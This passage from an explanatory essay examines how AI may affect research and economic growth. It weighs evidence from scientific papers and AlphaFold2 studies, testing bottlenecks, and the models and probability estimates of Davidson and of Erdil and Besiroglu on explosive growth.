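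An earlier version, dated March 31, 2026, reached the more dramatic conclusion that with full automation, firms would combine only practically identical ideas. This followed from a formula in which AI's usefulness depended on the share of tasks left to people, and so fell to zero when AI did everything. Bazzichi and colleagues justified the formula by arguing that AI tends to favor well-explored fields and gives different researchers the same suggestions. They removed this assumed decline when they revised the paper, so the retreat to nearby ideas now comes from competition, which makes the newer result more informative.

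They also find that firms are usually more cautious than is best for society, because a firm ignores what later innovators and consumers gain from its discovery. In the model, this holds whenever a typical discovery adds less than about 172% to the stock of knowledge, which is an easy condition to meet.

### Evidence from scientific papers and proteins

Two kinds of evidence bear on whether AI leads researchers toward familiar ground. The broadest evidence comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Hao, Xu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers relied on AI. Against experts' labels, the model had an F1-score of 0.875 out of 1, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and missed papers. According to Physics World, the papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover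 biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations, and became research leaders about 1.4 years earlier. Yet research that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

The threefold difference is probably a poor estimate of how much AI helps a given scientist, because productive or well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt new tools, and papers are an imperfect measure of useful ideas. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study by Kusumegi and colleagues of more recent papers, from 2018 to 2024, which linked language model use to a 36% to 60% increase in output, depending on the preprint repository. The study also found that AI-assisted searches drew on more diverse knowledge. The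 narrowing that Hao and colleagues measured is therefore not settled, and it could partly reflect scientists sensibly choosing problems that AI makes easier.

AlphaFold2 offers a cleaner test of how AI affects research. Finding a protein's shape used to take months or years of laboratory work, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released free AlphaFold2 predictions of the shapes of hundreds of thousands of proteins. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) compared research on proteins whose shapes were unknown before the release with research on proteins whose shapes were already known. Because the predictions arrived suddenly and mattered more for the first group, the difference between the groups is less likely to reflect which scientists chose to use AI.

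Basic research on proteins without a known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins with one, so AI drew attention to less familiar proteins. Laboratories kept determining structures by experiment at nearly the same rate, and researchers seem to have used AI's predictions to help with experiments rather than replace them. Hill and Stein found no sign so far that early-stage drug development was targeting the proteins with newly predicted structures.

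In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) reached a different conclusion about the experiments. They compared proteins for which AlphaFold2 made better and worse predictions, using a sample of 530,495. Where usable predictions covered the whole protein, scientists deposited 41% more experimental structures and did 64% more follow-up work on proteins they had already studied. Overall, experiments shifted toward proteins closer to existing knowledge.

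The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Hill and Stein's figure of 15% to 40% describes research that builds on protein structures, while Mohnen and Gans counted the structures themselves. AI could widen the research that builds on structures while narrowing the work on the structures themselves. Together, the studies give little support to a general rule that AI favors either near or distant combinations.

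### Where testing is cheap

The lack of an effect on drug development is what we would expect if testing limits progress, but it is weak evidence because drug projects take years to start. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, a talk based on joint work with Agrawal and McHale, Oettl (2026) concludes that AI has moved the bottleneck in drug discovery from choosing molecules to testing them. He estimates that there are about 10^60 druglike molecules, of which AI can screen billions. Clinical trials, however, take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. Chip designers face a similar problem. AI can lay out a circuit in hours instead of months, but a factory still has to make the chip and engineers have to check that it is reliable.

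In software, by contrast, almost every stage takes place on a computer. An AI system can write a program, run it, find the fault and try again thousands of times without waiting for a laboratory or a factory. Mathematics has a similar advantage when researchers write proofs in a formal language, because software such as Lean can then check each step automatically. Agrawal and colleagues point out that people still judge whether the result was worth proving.

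In Weitzman's terms, which Oettl doesn't use, these fields differ in processing capacity. If a computer can run the test, an economy can expand that capacity by buying more computers. But some drug trials require patients to take a drug for years. Better predictions can reduce the number of trials that fail, but more computers can't make the remaining ones finish much sooner.

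## AI as a substitute for researchers and the case for explosive growth

In the models discussed so far, AI helps researchers choose which combinations to test, and people still do much of the work. The case for explosive growth rests on the stronger assumption that AI could replace workers throughout the economy, including researchers. Davidson (2021) made this case in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), at the research institute Epoch AI, made a similar case in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, which they revised in 2024. Both arguments depend on which inputs an economy can increase by investing its output.

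### Turning output into workers

A modern economy can invest in more machines but not in more people. For most of history, though, more output led to more people, because food was scarce and a larger harvest kept more of them alive. More people had more ideas, which raised output further. Davidson thinks this loop helps explain why the growth of world output first passed 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

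The loop broke in about 1880, when families in richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose. Output still paid for machines and research, but more output no longer led to a larger population. Since 1900, income per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year. If AI systems could do any job more cheaply than a person, an economy could again turn output into workers by building more AI systems, and labor could accumulate as machines do.

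The historical evidence for this loop is suggestive but thin. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that were cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago and found that the ones with more people at the start had better technology by 1500. But five regions is a small sample, and Eurasia may have done well because it had more plants and animals worth domesticating. Estimates of output before 1500 are also so uncertain that growth may have been flat for thousands of years and then jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution. Davidson accepts this possibility but points out that growth could then jump again.

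Extending the historical curve is even less reliable. A model by his colleague David Roodman, fitted to data from 10,000 BCE onward, gives 2043 as the median date for explosive growth. It also implies that growth should have been about 7% in 2020, roughly twice the recent rate.

### When feedback makes growth accelerate

Even if an economy can build workers, growth speeds up only if the feedback outpaces the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu express this with a simple model:

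Y = A·K^β

K stands for everything the economy can build, including AI workers, and A is the level of technology. If β = 1, doubling K doubles output. A lower β means that something the economy can't build, such as land, holds output back. Technology improves according to:

(1/A)·dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ)·I^λ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and I is investment in research. The φ in this equation is different from the one in Jones's. It measures how fast ideas get harder to find, so a higher value is worse for growth, and it equals 1 minus Jones's φ. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy, −2.1 in Jones's notation, becomes 3.1 here. Growth accelerates if:

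λ/φ + β > 1

The first term is the long-run effect of research spending, so the condition requires increasing returns to K and research investment together. Bloom and colleagues' estimates put λ/φ at about 0.32, which means that each doubling of research investment eventually raises technology by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 25%. To meet the condition, β then has to be above 0.68.

| What the economy can build | β | λ/φ + β | Output after K and research investment double |
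|---|---|---|---|
| Machines only | 0.4 | 0.72 | 1.6 times as large |
| Machines and workers, if land has a weight of one-third | 0.67 | 0.99 | just under twice as large |
| Machines and workers, if land has a weight of one-tenth | 0.9 | 1.22 | 2.3 times as large |
| Everything | 1 | 1.32 | 2.5 times as large |

The 0.4 in the first row is capital's recent share of income. That row overstates how readily growth could accelerate in today's economy, because it assumes that research expands as easily as spending on it, although most researchers are people. One-third is a high estimate of land's share of output. Kremer took it from sharecropping contracts, and Davidson uses one-tenth in several of his own calculations. Unless the share of land or another fixed input is about one-third, being able to build workers is enough to make growth accelerate, even though ideas are getting harder to find.

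The condition gives the direction of growth but not its speed. β could also fall if land or energy became scarce as the economy expanded.

### Replacing only the researchers

If AI replaced only researchers, growth might not accelerate. Davidson discusses a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which machines do all the research but people still produce all the goods. Better technology raises output, which funds more research machines, but the number of production workers stays fixed. In Erdil and Besiroglu's notation, β is zero in this case, so λ/φ alone would have to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. At 0.32, it is far too low, and growth slows down.

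Davidson replies that automated researchers could work on automating everyone else's jobs. He also thinks ideas may be easier to find in the fields that matter most for building AI. He cites estimates of Jones's φ of about 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine learning software, compared with −2.1 for the whole economy. If AI systems improved the technology for making more AI systems, their number could grow super-exponentially, and they could then speed up research in every other field. The first reply is plausible, but it implies that AI would soon replace other workers too. The estimates give the second reply some support, though each comes from a single field and from a period when people did the research.

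### Weitzman's model in the same terms

Neither report lists *Recombinant Growth* among its sources. The closest link is in Davidson's footnotes, which twice cite Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's 2019 paper, which builds on Weitzman, for the idea that AI could raise the returns to research. Davidson's models, like Erdil and Besiroglu's, follow the tradition of Romer and Jones. These models require an estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find, but not a theory of where ideas come from.

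Weitzman's economy already pays for research out of its output, yet in his main case it grows at a steady rate rather than explosively, because the number of workers is fixed. In the square-root version of his model, output is √(K·A·L), where K is machines alone, A is the stock of ideas and L is the number of workers. In Erdil and Besiroglu's terms, β is 0.5 because machines have an exponent of one-half. λ/φ is also 0.5, because doubling research spending eventually doubles the stock of ideas, which raises output by a factor of √2. β and λ/φ add up to exactly 1, so growth neither speeds up nor slows down.

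Different weights on machines and ideas would still add up to 1, because Weitzman assumed constant returns to machines and idea-enhanced labor. This assumption, together with a constant cost of developing an idea, keeps growth steady. Davidson criticizes growth models in general for relying on such exact values, which he calls "knife-edge" conditions. If λ/φ were 0.32 instead of 0.5, the sum would be 0.82 and growth would fade.

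If the economy can also build workers, doubling machines, ideas and workers raises output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The sum becomes 1.5, and growth accelerates. With λ/φ at 0.32, the sum would still be 1.32.

Growth can accelerate slowly. If machines, ideas and workers each start out growing by 2% a year, output growth starts at about 3% a year and takes around 90 years to reach 30%. If they start out growing by 10% a year, output growth reaches 30% in about ten years. The starting rate depends largely on how cheaply the economy can build AI workers.

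Even if the research budget grew explosively, the number of candidate ideas would grow faster, so the capacity to process them would remain scarce. Weitzman's limit applies to the number of ideas each dollar can produce, not to the number of dollars spent. It therefore rules out explosive growth caused only by a growing supply of combinations, but not explosive growth caused by a growing supply of workers.

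In his model, money already buys research, so AI that replaces just researchers matters only if it makes development cheaper. Growth then keeps accelerating only if costs keep falling or AI also replaces the workers who produce everything else.

### Explosive growth without new ideas

Erdil and Besiroglu have a second argument that doesn't require any technological progress. If an economy can build both workers and machines, it can grow at a steady rate by making more of each. They assume that labor has a weight of 0.7 and calculate that growth exceeds 30% a year if:

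c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Here c is the cost of an AI system that does one worker's job, and s is the share of output that the economy saves. The estimate of c assumes that matching the human brain takes 10^15 computer operations per second. At the hardware prices used in the estimate, c is about $15,000 per worker, so an economy would have to save 20% of its output. Western countries have often saved that much.

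The result depends heavily on the guess about how much computing it takes to match the brain. If it takes 10^16 operations per second, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produces. The price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, which would cut the cost of an AI worker by a factor of 16 in a decade. But the calculation leaves out robots and ignores the effect that enormous demand would have on the price of chips. If equipment wore out at 30% a year, the required saving rate would double to 40%. The argument shows that building AI workers could be enough to produce growth above 30%, but the numbers are too rough to predict that growth.

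Growth in this model is explosive but only exponential, and new combinations of ideas play no part in it.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that if AI couldn't also speed up research, explosive growth would be harder, because people may not want ever more copies of the goods they already have. But they point out that raising everyone in a country to the living standards of its richest residents would multiply output many times without any new inventions.

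### Tasks that AI can't do

AI might automate most of the economy and still leave a few essential tasks to people. In Davidson's example of a cheese sandwich, machines make the bread and the cheese but a person has to put them together, so the number of sandwiches depends on how fast that person works. Economists call such a step a weak link. Farming shows the same effect. It became far more productive over the past few centuries, but people wanted only so much food, so farming shrank as a share of the economy and now has little effect on overall growth.

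Aghion, Jones and Jones showed that a single task of this kind can eventually limit growth, however good machines become at everything else. That still leaves room for a large one-time increase. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate its size by assuming that AI supplies unlimited amounts of every automated task, while all other resources move to the tasks that remain. Output then rises by a factor of:

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

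Here f is the share of tasks that AI can't do cheaply, and ρ is a negative number. The lower ρ is, the harder it is for one task to make up for another. Output rises 100-fold if f is 10% and ρ is −1, but only eightfold if f is 25% and ρ is −2.

The speed of automation matters as much as its extent. A 100-fold rise would allow about 18 years of growth at 30% a year, and an eightfold rise would allow about eight. Spread over 30 years, the same rises would mean average growth of about 17% and 7% a year, respectively. A period of explosive growth is therefore possible despite weak links, but only if automation is quick.

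These figures are probably too high for the early years of automation, because the supply of AI labor would be limited. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers. They also guessed ρ from evidence on how well machines replace workers, which may be a poor guide to how well one task replaces another.

Davidson argues that a weak link may not last. A huge automated research effort could go into removing it, or companies could reorganize their work to avoid it. Some jobs, such as carer or priest, might remain because customers want a human to do them. But if even one group didn't share that preference, its economy could grow explosively and eventually dominate world output.

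Testing new ideas could be a bottleneck. In Weitzman's model, twice the money buys twice the processing capacity, but money can't do much to shorten a long drug trial. Davidson lists physical experiments, regulation and the transport of materials as possible bottlenecks. He replies that there would be huge incentives to remove them, that China's economy grew by almost 10% a year for four decades, and that people already manage companies growing by 30% a year. None of this shows that tests could be much faster. Davidson writes that he spent very little time on bottlenecks, and his treatment of them is the weakest part of his case.

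Land and energy seem less likely to stop growth early. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land, and the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use. Even with no gains in efficiency, these limits would allow output to grow roughly a hundredfold.

### How likely the authors think it is

In 2021 Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%. He gave a 45% chance that by 2080 AI would be able to do any job a top worker could do remotely, and a 60% chance of explosive growth if that happened. He got the 60% by multiplying an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth by a 75% chance that no unexpected bottleneck would prevent it. Multiplying 45% by 60% gives 27%, and he allowed a small extra chance for causes other than AI. He wrote that on a different day he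 might have put the overall probability at 15% or 60%, and in the main text he claimed only that it was more than 10%.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They considered nine objections, including regulation, slow automation and the difficulty of making AI reliable, and found none of them decisive. They also warned against too much confidence in their estimate, because it applies growth models to conditions that nobody has observed. (They describe Davidson's 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but it is his overall estimate.)

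The economists in a survey published in 2018 did not expect explosive growth. All of them thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than about 6% a year on average through 2100. But they saw growth data only from the twentieth century and received no information about AI, so the survey is weak evidence of what they would think of the arguments for explosive growth.

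Davidson's 45% is the number most likely to be out of date, because it rests on forecasts made before ChatGPT's release in 2022. If AI were certain to reach that level by 2080, the rest of his reasoning would imply about a 60% probability of explosive growth.
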